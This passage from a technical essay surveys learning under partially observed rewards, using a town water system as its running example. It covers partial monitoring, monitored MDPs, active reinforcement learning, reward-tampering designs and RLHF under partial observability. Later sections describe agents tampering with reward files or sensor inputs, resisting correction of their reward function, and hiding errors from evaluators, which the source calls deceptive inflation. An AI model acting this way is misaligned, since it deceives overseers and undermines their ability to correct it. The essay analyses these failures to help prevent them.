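
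A simpler remedy is available when the people who train the system are still there after it stops. The town's engineers could define the reward by what they will be able to measure, including after the control room has flooded. The system would still need a model to predict those measurements, and it could not correct that model from its own experience.

### How the price of information affects regret

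Some rewards are neither visible at every step nor permanently hidden, and a system can learn about them by giving something up. The theory of *partial monitoring* classifies these cases exactly for simple repeated games. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game of T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an action, the environment produces an outcome, and the learner suffers a loss that it does not see, receiving only a feedback signal. The learner knows in advance the tables that determine the losses and signals. Regret here means the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight, which is a weaker standard than a policy that knows everything.

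*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter that labels each message "spam" or "not spam". The filter loses 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and gets no feedback on whether it was right. It can also answer "don't know" for a loss of c, which reveals whether the message was spam. Changing c produces three of the four classes of game, and removing the "don't know" option produces the fourth.

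| Cost of "don't know" | Class | Worst-case regret | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < c ≤ 1/2 | Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| c > 1/2 | Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Not available | Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

The threshold is 1/2 because a filter with no information loses 1/2 per message by guessing. If the penalty for asking is below 1/2, asking is the best action whenever spam and legitimate mail are about equally common, so the filter gets information when it is most useful, without additional loss. If the penalty is above 1/2, learning always adds to the filter's loss.

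A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. Suppose the filter asks m times, which adds regret proportional to m. It can then estimate the share of spam with an error of about 1/√m, and an error of that size can add about T/√m of regret over the remaining messages. The sum m + T/√m is smallest when m is about T^(2/3), and the sum is then also about T^(2/3). Kosoy's bound grows at a similar rate. Ignoring the logarithm, a cube-root regret per step over a horizon of T = 1/(1 − γ) steps comes to T^(2/3) in total.

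What decides the class in general is whether the learner can estimate *differences* between losses. Two actions a and b are *globally observable* if there are numbers v such that, for every outcome i,

Σ v(k, signal from action k under i) = loss of a under i − loss of b under i, summed over all actions k

Actions a and b are *locally observable* if the equation can be solved using only actions that are also optimal wherever a and b are both optimal. For the spam filter, the difference between "spam" and "not spam" is −1 for a spam message and +1 for a legitimate one. We can solve the equation by assigning −1 to the answer "spam" and +1 to the answer "legitimate" after "don't know", and 0 to everything else. Without the option to ask, every signal is the same for both kinds of message, so the sum cannot be −1 for one and +1 for the other. That version of the game has the same structure as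 Kosoy's left-or-right example.

A game is hopeless if at least one pair of actions whose regions of optimality share a border fails the global condition. It is hard if all such pairs meet the global condition but some fail the local one. Bartók and colleagues show that games where the learner sees its own loss are never hard or hopeless. A seller who learns only whether each buyer accepted the price, not how much the buyer would have paid, plays a hard game.

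They also give a hopeless game in which the feedback is quite informative. Action A has losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 under six outcomes, and action B has the same losses in reverse order. The signal identifies each of the first four outcomes but does not separate the fifth from the sixth. The learner therefore knows after every round which action would have been better, but it can still fail to learn which is better on average. Suppose outcome 1 occurs 45 per cent of the time and the ambiguous signal 55 per cent. If the ambiguous rounds are all outcome 5, A is better by 0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 3 = 0.6 per round. If they are all outcome 6, B is better by 0.5. A sensor that detects contamination but not its severity could put the town in the same position.

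The classification holds in several settings. Bartók and colleagues proved it for random outcomes. They also proved it for outcomes that an opponent fixes in advance, except in certain "degenerate" games. Lattimore and Szepesvári then proved it for the degenerate games, which include the spam filter with c exactly 1/2. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) reports the same conditions and rates, up to logarithmic factors, for games with a linear structure.

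These games have no states that carry over from one round to the next, so they don't cover a pipe that corrodes. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies environments with such states, where the system may never see some rewards. The regret classes also count every mistake made while learning. If the town can test its system before using it, the town may care only about the quality of the final policy, which *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) studies. Mistakes made to gain information then matter less, but a hopeless game still can't be learned.

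### Looking for two states that no test separates

A designer can check whether any observation could reveal the reward before the system does any learning. The designer lists the states to which the objective assigns different values. For each state, the designer writes down the probability of every available observation after every available sequence of actions, such as flushing a main, waiting a day and then testing a tap. If two states have different values but identical probabilities throughout, the system cannot learn to prefer the better one from any amount of experience.

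Comparing pairs is not enough. In the example with a single water sample, any two of the four conditions differ on at least one test, yet the objective is still not observable. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives a condition that detects both problems. It represents each possible test result as a column listing that result's probability in each state. A linear function of the predicted test results can reproduce the hidden reward exactly if and only if the column of the reward's values in each state is a weighted sum of those columns.

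For the water sample, take the conditions in the order "passes both", "passes only lead", "passes only bacteria" and "fails both". The columns are then:

- Passing the lead test: 1, 1, 0, 0
- Passing the bacteria test: 1, 0, 1, 0
- A result that is always true: 1, 1, 1, 1
- The objective: 1, 0, 0, 0

The last condition requires the weight on the always-true result to be 0. By the middle two conditions, the other weights must also be 0, so no weighted sum gives the objective's 1 in the first position.

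When no reward based on predicted observations matches the true reward, using the closest one can produce a poor policy. In one of Baisero and Amato's examples, an agent carries loads along a corridor. It sees roughly where it is but not whether it is carrying anything. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving empty at the loading end or loaded at the unloading end. The closest reward based on predicted observations gives 0.5 at either end, loaded or not, so the best policy under that reward is to walk to one end and stay there. That policy's average return on the true reward was 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random movement. Of the 63 problems tested, nearly all of them standard examples from the literature, 8 had no matching reward based on predicted observations.

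Failing this test does not always make a task impossible. The agent in the corridor can remember that it last visited the loading end and infer that it is loaded, if the designer has told it how loading works. Kosoy uses the term "semi-instrumental" for rewards that may depend on the past record as well as the current instrumental state. The town could similarly use its records to infer which lead pipes its crews have replaced. But if the designer's account of loading or the town's records were wrong, no later observation would correct the inference.

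Suppose an industrial solvent can enter the town's water, and neither the sensors nor the laboratory's tests react to it. The objective is 1 when all the water is clean and 0.8 when there is solvent in the main that serves 200 households. Every available test has the same probability of each result in both states, so any reward built from predicted test results must give both states the same value. The closest fit to the objective is 0.9 for each. Training on that reward gives the system no reason to keep the solvent out.

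If the solvent comes from one of two wells, and the town must draw from one each day without knowing which is clean, its situation matches Kosoy's example. If each well is equally likely to be the clean one, every schedule loses an average of 0.1 per day compared with always using the clean well, which amounts to 36,500 household-days of unsafe water over a year.

Before concluding that no observation could reveal the reward, the designer should look beyond the instruments already installed. If the solvent raises the expected number of clinic visits among those 200 households from 4 a week to 6, visit counts can help distinguish the two states. This would be slow, since the gap takes about 11 weeks to reach three standard deviations if visits are independent. When the only observations are people's ratings, the designer can apply the same check to what the raters see. Whatever remains unsettled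 is the ambiguity of their feedback.

The check covers only states that somebody has listed, so it cannot protect the town from a contaminant nobody has imagined. It can also pass a solvent that causes illness only after thirty years, because the illness is observable, though far too late for training. Kosoy's comparison with an undetectable monster doesn't apply to such a solvent, because it harms people whether or not the town can measure it in time. The designer has to deal with the solvent outside the learned reward, by buying a test that reacts to it or by keeping it away from the wells.

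## Estimating the hidden reward and paying to check it

When an observation does depend on the condition that the designer cares about, the system can use it to estimate that condition. Suppose that 90 per cent of the town's taps are safe, and that a chlorine sensor reads normal at 95 per cent of safe taps and at 30 per cent of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then divides by the total:

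P(safe | normal) = 0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.855 / 0.885 ≈ 0.97

P(safe | low) = 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70) = 0.045 / 0.115 ≈ 0.39

If a safe tap is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0, these probabilities are also the expected rewards. When 44 of the 50 sensors read normal and 6 read low, the expected number of households with safe water is about 45 among the 50 with sensors and 855 among the other 950, so the expected value of the objective is 0.90.

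If all 50 sensors read low, the same arithmetic gives 0.87, which is surely too high. Fifty low readings at once suggest a failure at the treatment works, which would affect the other 950 taps too. The calculation leaves this out because it treats every tap separately.

When the state changes over time, the system predicts the change before it applies the new observation. The agent in the corridor of four squares got its figures this way. It began with a probability of 1/3 on each plain square. After a move east, the last square has a probability of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 and the goal has 1/3. The agent does not see the goal, so it rules that square out and divides 0.30 by the remaining 2/3, which gives 0.45 for the last square. Repeating the two steps raises this to 0.74.

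More readings help only to the extent that their errors are independent. With independent errors, three normal readings would raise the probability that a tap is safe to 99.7 per cent. But if the unsafe taps that read normal are the ones with lead pipes, they will read normal every day, and the probability stays at 97 per cent.

### What a laboratory test is worth

Suppose that flushing a pipe reduces the reward by 0.2 and always makes the water safe. If the water is already safe with probability p, leaving the pipe alone is worth p and flushing it is worth 0.8. A perfectly accurate test would let the town flush only when necessary, which is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.8. The value of the test is the difference between this amount and the larger of p and 0.8.

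| Sensor reading | Best choice without a test | Worth | Worth with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (p = 0.966) | Leave it alone | 0.966 | 0.993 | 0.027 |
| Low (p = 0.391) | Flush | 0.800 | 0.878 | 0.078 |

At a price of 0.05, the town should buy the test after a low reading but not after a normal one. After a low reading, the test can prevent unnecessary flushing. After a normal one, it could catch the few unsafe taps the town would have left alone. The test would be worth most, 0.16, at p = 0.8, where the town has no reason to prefer either choice.

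These figures also assume that a test result is useful for only one decision. If a pipe's condition stays the same for 30 days and an unsafe pipe needs flushing every day, a test after a normal reading is worth 30 × 0.027 = 0.81.

A less accurate test can have no value. Suppose the test passes every safe tap but also one unsafe tap in five. After a low reading, a pass raises the probability of safety only to 0.76, which is still below 0.8, so the town flushes whatever the result and the test is worth nothing. Two such tests with independent errors are worth about 0.059 together, because two passes raise the probability to 0.94. A system that considers one test at a time would never buy the first one.

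### The cost of computing an exact answer

A single tap needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but planning over many steps is much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. Madani, Hanks and Condon later proved that when a run has no fixed end and no discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy achieves a given expected return. Discounting makes this easier, because a planner can ignore the distant future and still bound the error.

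These results concern the worst case, but ordinary problems also become too large to solve exactly. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among K options, each of which succeeds or fails with an unknown probability. Over n rounds, the number of beliefs that an exact planner must consider grows as n^(2K). For 1,000 rounds, that is about 10¹² beliefs with two options and 10³⁶ with six.

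Designers therefore approximate the belief, the search or both. They can represent the belief with a few thousand sampled states instead of a full distribution. To shorten the search, point-based methods calculate the best action only at a sample of beliefs that the system is likely to reach. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many futures from the current belief and concentrates on actions that did well in earlier simulations.

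### Paying for each look at the reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay a fixed price c to see the reward. It tries to maximise total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus total payments. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two treatments in which evaluating each further patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good, and the doctors must decide whether to continue.

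When there are only repeated choices and no changing state, this is one of the "hard" games of partial monitoring. Krueger and colleagues explain why. An agent that sees every reward without penalty loses very little by comparing two nearly equal options, because the worse one is only slightly worse. When each look carries a penalty of c, the agent loses at least c per look, however small the difference between the options.

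The best strategy in these games is to pay for observations for a while and then stop for good. After a round without observing, the agent has the same information and less time to use it, so if an observation wasn't worth the price before, it won't be worth it now. Deciding when to stop is difficult because one more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best. An agent that values observations one at a time therefore stops too early, as the town would with its inaccurate test.

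Krueger and colleagues propose a *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates the number m of consecutive looks that it would need to change its mind about the best option. It keeps paying as long as

c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the current best option now)

where α is a setting that the designer tunes. In the town, two passes from the inaccurate test would change the decision to flush after a low reading, so m = 2. At a price of 0.02 per test, the left side is 0.04. Committing to flush now has an expected regret of 0.078, the value of a perfect test. With α = 1, the heuristic therefore buys the first test.

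In experiments with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic did not quite beat the best alternative at either price, but it was more consistent across prices. Two of the alternatives sometimes did badly because they ignored the price.

In environments with changing states, some rewards are not worth learning. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for being there could not improve a player's choices. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing each reward by comparing the policies an agent would follow with and without that knowledge. The number of times the agent looks at a reward is then proportional to this value and to the number of remaining episodes, and inversely proportional to the penalty for looking. This method worked well in an environment where most states were unavoidable. In a ten-state chain, the agent looked too often,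 and when the penalty was high, an agent that never looked did remarkably well.

The usual exploration methods fail here. An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain rewards are as high as they could plausibly be and plans as if it knew them, so it has no reason to give up reward to observe them. Thompson sampling fails in the same way because it draws one plausible world at random and plans for that world. A learner that compares the returns of its actions learns not to observe the reward, because observing it lowers the return of every action by c.

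Schulze and Evans avoid this by treating the agent's belief about the rewards as part of the state. Observing a reward then has value because it leads to a better-informed state. They first tried an existing tree-search method that should find the best policy given unlimited simulations. When the agent had to choose between two options with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, it almost never chose to observe the reward during 30 rounds, although the best strategy begins by doing so. Most actions in the method's simulations did not use what the simulated agent had learned, so information appeared worthless.

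Their own version lets the simulated agent learn during each simulation. With more than about 15 rounds, it came close to the best possible return, but it needed 200,000 simulations per decision. On 25 small random environments it averaged 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that looks at each action's reward the first N times. On the largest test, with 10 states and 250 steps, the simple rule did better, scoring 42.9 against 32.9. The tests somewhat favored the simple rule, because rewards varied by similar amounts everywhere and one value of N suited them all. Even so, a designer with a large problem and little computing power should probably try the simple rule first.

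### A monitor that controls what the system sees

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see the current reward if it pays. But the town's laboratory closes on Sundays, and its only sampling van may be on the far side of town. A *monitored Markov decision process* can represent such restrictions. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes it as an ordinary MDP with a second process attached, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. The van's location would be a monitor state, sending the van somewhere would be a monitor action, and the cost of its fuel would be a negative monitor reward.

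At each step the monitor shows either the environment's reward or a blank, written ⊥. The agent's return includes the monitor's rewards and all the environment's rewards, whether or not the agent saw them. A blank therefore doesn't mean the reward was zero, just as a task doesn't change when the supervisor goes home and nobody is there to score it.

Parisi and colleagues use a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right to show how optimism fails in this setting. The agent starts near the small coin. It can press a button that makes the coins' rewards visible, but pressing it reduces the agent's total reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button. An optimistic agent begins by giving both coins the same high value, so it goes to the nearer one. Because it can't see the reward it receives, it has no reason to lower its estimate,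 and it keeps collecting the small coin forever. It would have to press the button to learn which coin is better, but it avoids doing so because it already knows about the penalty.

The algorithm keeps exploration separate from estimates of value. At every step t, it finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and calculates log t / N, where N is the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries that action. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent would need to have tried every pair at least 7 times by step 1,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000. Exploration never ends, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

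Parisi and colleagues prove that this converges to an optimal policy under several assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The monitor must be truthful, meaning that any reward it displays is the real one. Every environment reward must also be visible under some condition that the agent can reach. The proof guarantees eventual convergence but does not establish how long it takes.

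### Rewards that the monitor never shows

Many monitored problems break the last assumption. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* calls such a problem "unsolvable", because several reward functions fit everything the agent could ever see and may call for different policies. The paper's standard of success is the *minimax-optimal* policy, the best policy if every reward the monitor never shows has its lowest possible value. Suppose an agent knows that going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake, but can never see the result of going left. Under the minimax-optimal policy, the agent goes up, even if a more valuable treasure is on the left.

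The paper's algorithm has to be pessimistic about rewards that it cannot see without giving up on those that are merely hard to see. It uses two kinds of episode. In an "optimise" episode, it assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has never seen, and adds a bonus to the others that shrinks with experience. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it has not yet seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it uses this upper limit on the chance that the next attempt will succeed:

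1 − e^(−b/n)

With b = 3, the limit is 95 per cent after one failure, 26 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred, so the agent has less and less reason to try again. In the practical version, the number of "observe" episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

The paper proves the first limit on how long learning takes in this setting. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all steps except a number that grows, ignoring logarithms, as

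|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. The limit is twenty times larger for a monitor that displays rewards one time in twenty than for one that always displays them, and the paper shows that this dependence on ρ is nearly unavoidable. The limit is too loose to use for planning, because at γ = 0.99 the discount factor alone contributes ten billion.

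In the experiments, the agent had to reach a treasure while avoiding a snake and several cells whose reward the monitor never showed. The new algorithm found the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. With the 2024 algorithm, the agent kept walking through the hidden cells, because the algorithm's initial guesses about them were random and were never corrected. The new algorithm needed about 30 per cent fewer steps when it was given the monitor's rules in advance. The new algorithm did better than the 2024 algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5.

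The hidden cells in that experiment did have the worst possible reward, −10, so pessimism was bound to do well. In the town it could do badly. Suppose the system never observes the condition of the 950 taps without sensors, but flushing is known to always work. Pessimism would make the system flush all 950 pipes every day, which is worth 950 × 0.8 = 760. If 90 per cent of those taps are safe, leaving them alone is worth 855. Pessimism would then lose the equivalent of 95 households' water every day, and it would be the better choice only if fewer than 80 per cent of the taps were safe. A designer who has good reason to believe the 90 per cent figure should use it.

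### Extending visible rewards to places without a monitor

Both algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action, so they learn nothing about one tap from another. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) instead train a neural network to predict rewards from the examples that the monitor displays. A second network learns to act using these predictions. They test this on a robot that waters plants in a simulated room with more than 10¹⁸ possible states, too many to list in a table.

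In the simplest version, the robot can give up 0.2 in reward at any step to see its reward for that step. A robot that filled in unseen rewards with predictions soon learned to water the plants and stopped checking. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zeros checked at every step. Another, which discarded every step with an unseen reward, learned to check whenever it watered a plant.

In the next version, the monitor covers only the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, since nothing the robot sees rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. The robot still watered them correctly because the network treated plants on both sides as alike, which they were, though the data did not establish it. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half, where watering them incurs a penalty that the monitor never shows, the robot watered them about as often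 as the other plants.

As a remedy, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The most cautious version trains its policy by repeatedly drawing ten of these networks and improving the policy's score under the one that scores it lowest. They tested it with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. The original robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4 times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants, although the figure varied greatly between runs. The cautious version watered that type about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more.

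This works when the networks disagree about an unfamiliar case. But a house with lead pipes may match its neighbours in every reading the town has, and then all 500 networks would make the same mistake. The town would do better to test a few houses of each age and pipe material than to train more networks on the same 50 taps.

### Altering the reward function

The monitored algorithms assume that any displayed reward is true. A capable system could make that assumption false by interfering with the process that produces its reward. Suppose the town rewards the system for the share of sensors that read within limits stored in a file, and 44 of the 50 do. The system could widen the limits, or it could set the valves so that freshly treated water runs past the sensors but little of it reaches residents elsewhere. Either would raise the daily reward from 0.88 to 1.00, a total discounted gain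 of 12 with γ = 0.99.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the change to the file reward function tampering and describe the trick with the valves as tampering with the reward function's input. They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but not certain.

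For an ordinary agent, a chain does run through the reward function. The agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, is to have the agent at time k score all future states with its current function:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over future times t

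Switching to a more generous reward function tomorrow would then add nothing to today's score. But tomorrow's function will still determine tomorrow's actions. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to protect its current function from everyone, including the people trying to correct it. An agent that plans as if its later actions will follow the current function has no incentive to change the function or to stop others from changing it.

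Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid where the user wants diamonds. The agent's initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can visit the user to have the function corrected, or it can reverse the setting for rocks or for diamonds itself.

| Design | Best behaviour for the agent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, then collects both |
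| Current function, taking later changes into account | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning of the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, if it trusts the correction, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The design that ignores later changes has no incentive to tamper if two assumptions hold. The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not future reward functions. The design that anticipates changes needs a third assumption, that reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise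 the agent might change its function to learn something from the user's reaction. However, the design that ignores changes will not defend the reward function against accidents.

*Direct learning* treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and everything people say or do about it as evidence. The agent cannot change that fact, and under adapted versions of all three assumptions its only incentive is to get better evidence. The designer must specify how likely each piece of evidence is under each possible reward, and the agent can't check these probabilities because it never observes the intended reward. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to lead mattering, and an engineer then tells it to count lead. If engineers send such a message 80 per cent of the time when lead matters and 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.90. If the designer had entered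 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would rise only to 0.31, and the agent might largely ignore a valid correction. The incentive to get better evidence can also lead to bad behaviour, such as forcing people to answer questions about their preferences.

In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises the reward function that people would have chosen if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent gains nothing by manipulating people, because the manipulation would not have happened under that policy. The designer doesn't have to specify what people's messages mean, but the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict what people would have done. It may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either learning design with indifference to changes in the learning process itself, so that the user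 could switch the agent off without resistance if the learning went wrong.

### Altering the evidence

None of these designs stops the trick with the valves, in which the agent gives the reward function misleading readings without changing the function itself. An agent that relies on the same sensors as the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act well. Separate sensors for the reward remove that reason, so the town should not assume that they are safer.

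A reward that depends on the full record of actions and observations can solve the problem in principle. If some fixed policy reliably does the job, the designer can reward the system only when the record matches that policy. But a designer who knew such a policy could install it directly. For the reward to be useful, the designer would need a way to recognise success however the system achieved it, which is much harder when the system can influence the observations.

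The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to reward the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. After the agent redirects treated water past the sensors, its model treats their readings as weak evidence about the other mains. Its estimate for those mains should not improve, so the trick earns it nothing. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent also has no incentive to alter its model if the reward function is fixed, the model is private, and the agent plans as if its later actions will follow the current model.

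This prevents tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's belief correctly. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that a pipe is safe as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then reward the retrained model for pipes it believes are unsafe. The observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether the task is succeeding, so this design does not work for the undetectable solvent.

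Everitt and colleagues support their claims with diagrams and small examples, and leave practical algorithms and experiments to later work. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would stop a sufficiently capable agent indefinitely, so they try to remove the agent's incentive to interfere with it. Their results apply to an agent that actually maximises the objective its designers gave it, and training may not produce one. Even such an agent could exploit errors in its world model or damage a sensor by accident, so the town would still have to limit how far the system optimises and check its measurements for interference.

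## Learning from people who see only part of what happened

So far, the resident who compares two weeks of water supply has either known what happened at every tap or seen two identical logs. Most real judges fall between these extremes. They see part of each run, guess the rest, and choose the run they think went better.

Lang and colleagues describe such a judge with a belief B. A run s is a whole sequence of world states, and the judge sees only the log o that it leaves behind. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each run that might lie behind the log. The log is worth the average return of those runs to her:

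(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all runs s

She chooses between two logs by the usual formula, with these averages in place of the actual returns. Her belief does not have to be accurate, since the theory allows any probability distribution.

### What ordinary RLHF optimises

Ordinary RLHF ignores B and treats the judge's choice between two logs as a choice between the runs themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead it to give every run the value of its log, up to an added constant:

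G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)), where O(s) is the log that run s produces

The designer wants the policy with the highest expected return, J, but training finds the one with the highest expected G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. J_obs measures how good the policy's runs look to the judge. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem.

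J_obs would equal J if the judge knew exactly which policy had produced the logs and reasoned perfectly about the environment, because she could then work out the policy's expected return without reading any logs. No real judge knows this much, and training keeps changing the policy.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case, from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

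### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any run, the judge's overestimate is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and her underestimate is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Averaging over the runs that a policy π produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy.
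- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy.

Inflation benefits a policy by making the judge think too well of its work. The problem with overjustification is less obvious, because the judge ends up better informed. Neither definition refers to intentions. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it on the details of last week's work. The adviser learns more than from a 15-minute summary, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

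Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, that the judge follows the model above and that comparisons are unlimited. Let π\* be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that RLHF wrongly prefers because it maximises J_obs without being truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

The result follows from one identity, which holds for every policy:

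J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Compared with π\*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a lower bound, in which J_obs − J must be larger for π_obs than for π\* by at least the true return that π_obs gives up.

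RLHF can still succeed under the theorem, because the same policy may maximise both J and J_obs. A designer can't tell whether a policy is bad by checking whether the judge overrates it. Lang and colleagues give examples of optimal policies that she overrates and suboptimal ones that she underrates.

### Two software installations

In the first worked example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. A working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the attempt, and a failure hidden this way subtracts another 1. The judge sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have hidden a failure.

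The next table gives two settings. In setting 1, the attempt succeeds half the time, and the judge assigns a 50 per cent probability to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing. In setting 2, the attempt succeeds one time in ten, and that probability is 90 per cent.

| Policy | Setting 1: J | Setting 1: J_obs | Setting 2: J | Setting 2: J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
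| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In setting 1, the judge values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and a logged failure at −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better to her, although logging them is actually better. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. RLHF would train the agent to log errors only if she thought the probability that a silent log hides an error was above five in six.

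Suspicion does harm in setting 2. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator rates a silent log very poorly, so RLHF chooses an attempt that will probably fail, to show that the agent has hidden nothing. This is overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is best, but RLHF does not choose it at any level of suspicion. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it produces either the same silent log or a visible success.

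In the second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent has installed the Python programming language and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, and the two are equally likely. By default, the log shows failures but not successes. A verbose setting shows successes too, but it subtracts 1 because the judge dislikes the long log it produces. If the log is silent, either NumPy is installed or the agent never tried to install it.

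| Policy | J | J_obs if she gives a silent success 90% | J_obs if she gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The figures leave out the value of Python, which is the same in every row. A trusting judge trains the agent to stop and gives it credit for work it hasn't done. This meets both definitions, because the judge slightly undervalues the default installation but doesn't undervalue stopping. A suspicious judge trains the agent to produce logs that she doesn't want to read. The learned policy switches from one to the other when her probability passes 30 per cent. RLHF never chooses the default installation, which is truly best, because stopping looks better at every level of trust.

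Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents across a range of penalties and beliefs. In every case of the first example and all but four of the second, the agents switched behaviour where the formulas predicted.

### What the feedback leaves open

Part of the failure comes from the false assumption that the judge saw everything. A designer who knew B could instead look for a return function that would lead a judge with this belief to give the answers she gave. Lang and colleagues call such return functions *feedback-compatible*, and there can be more than one.

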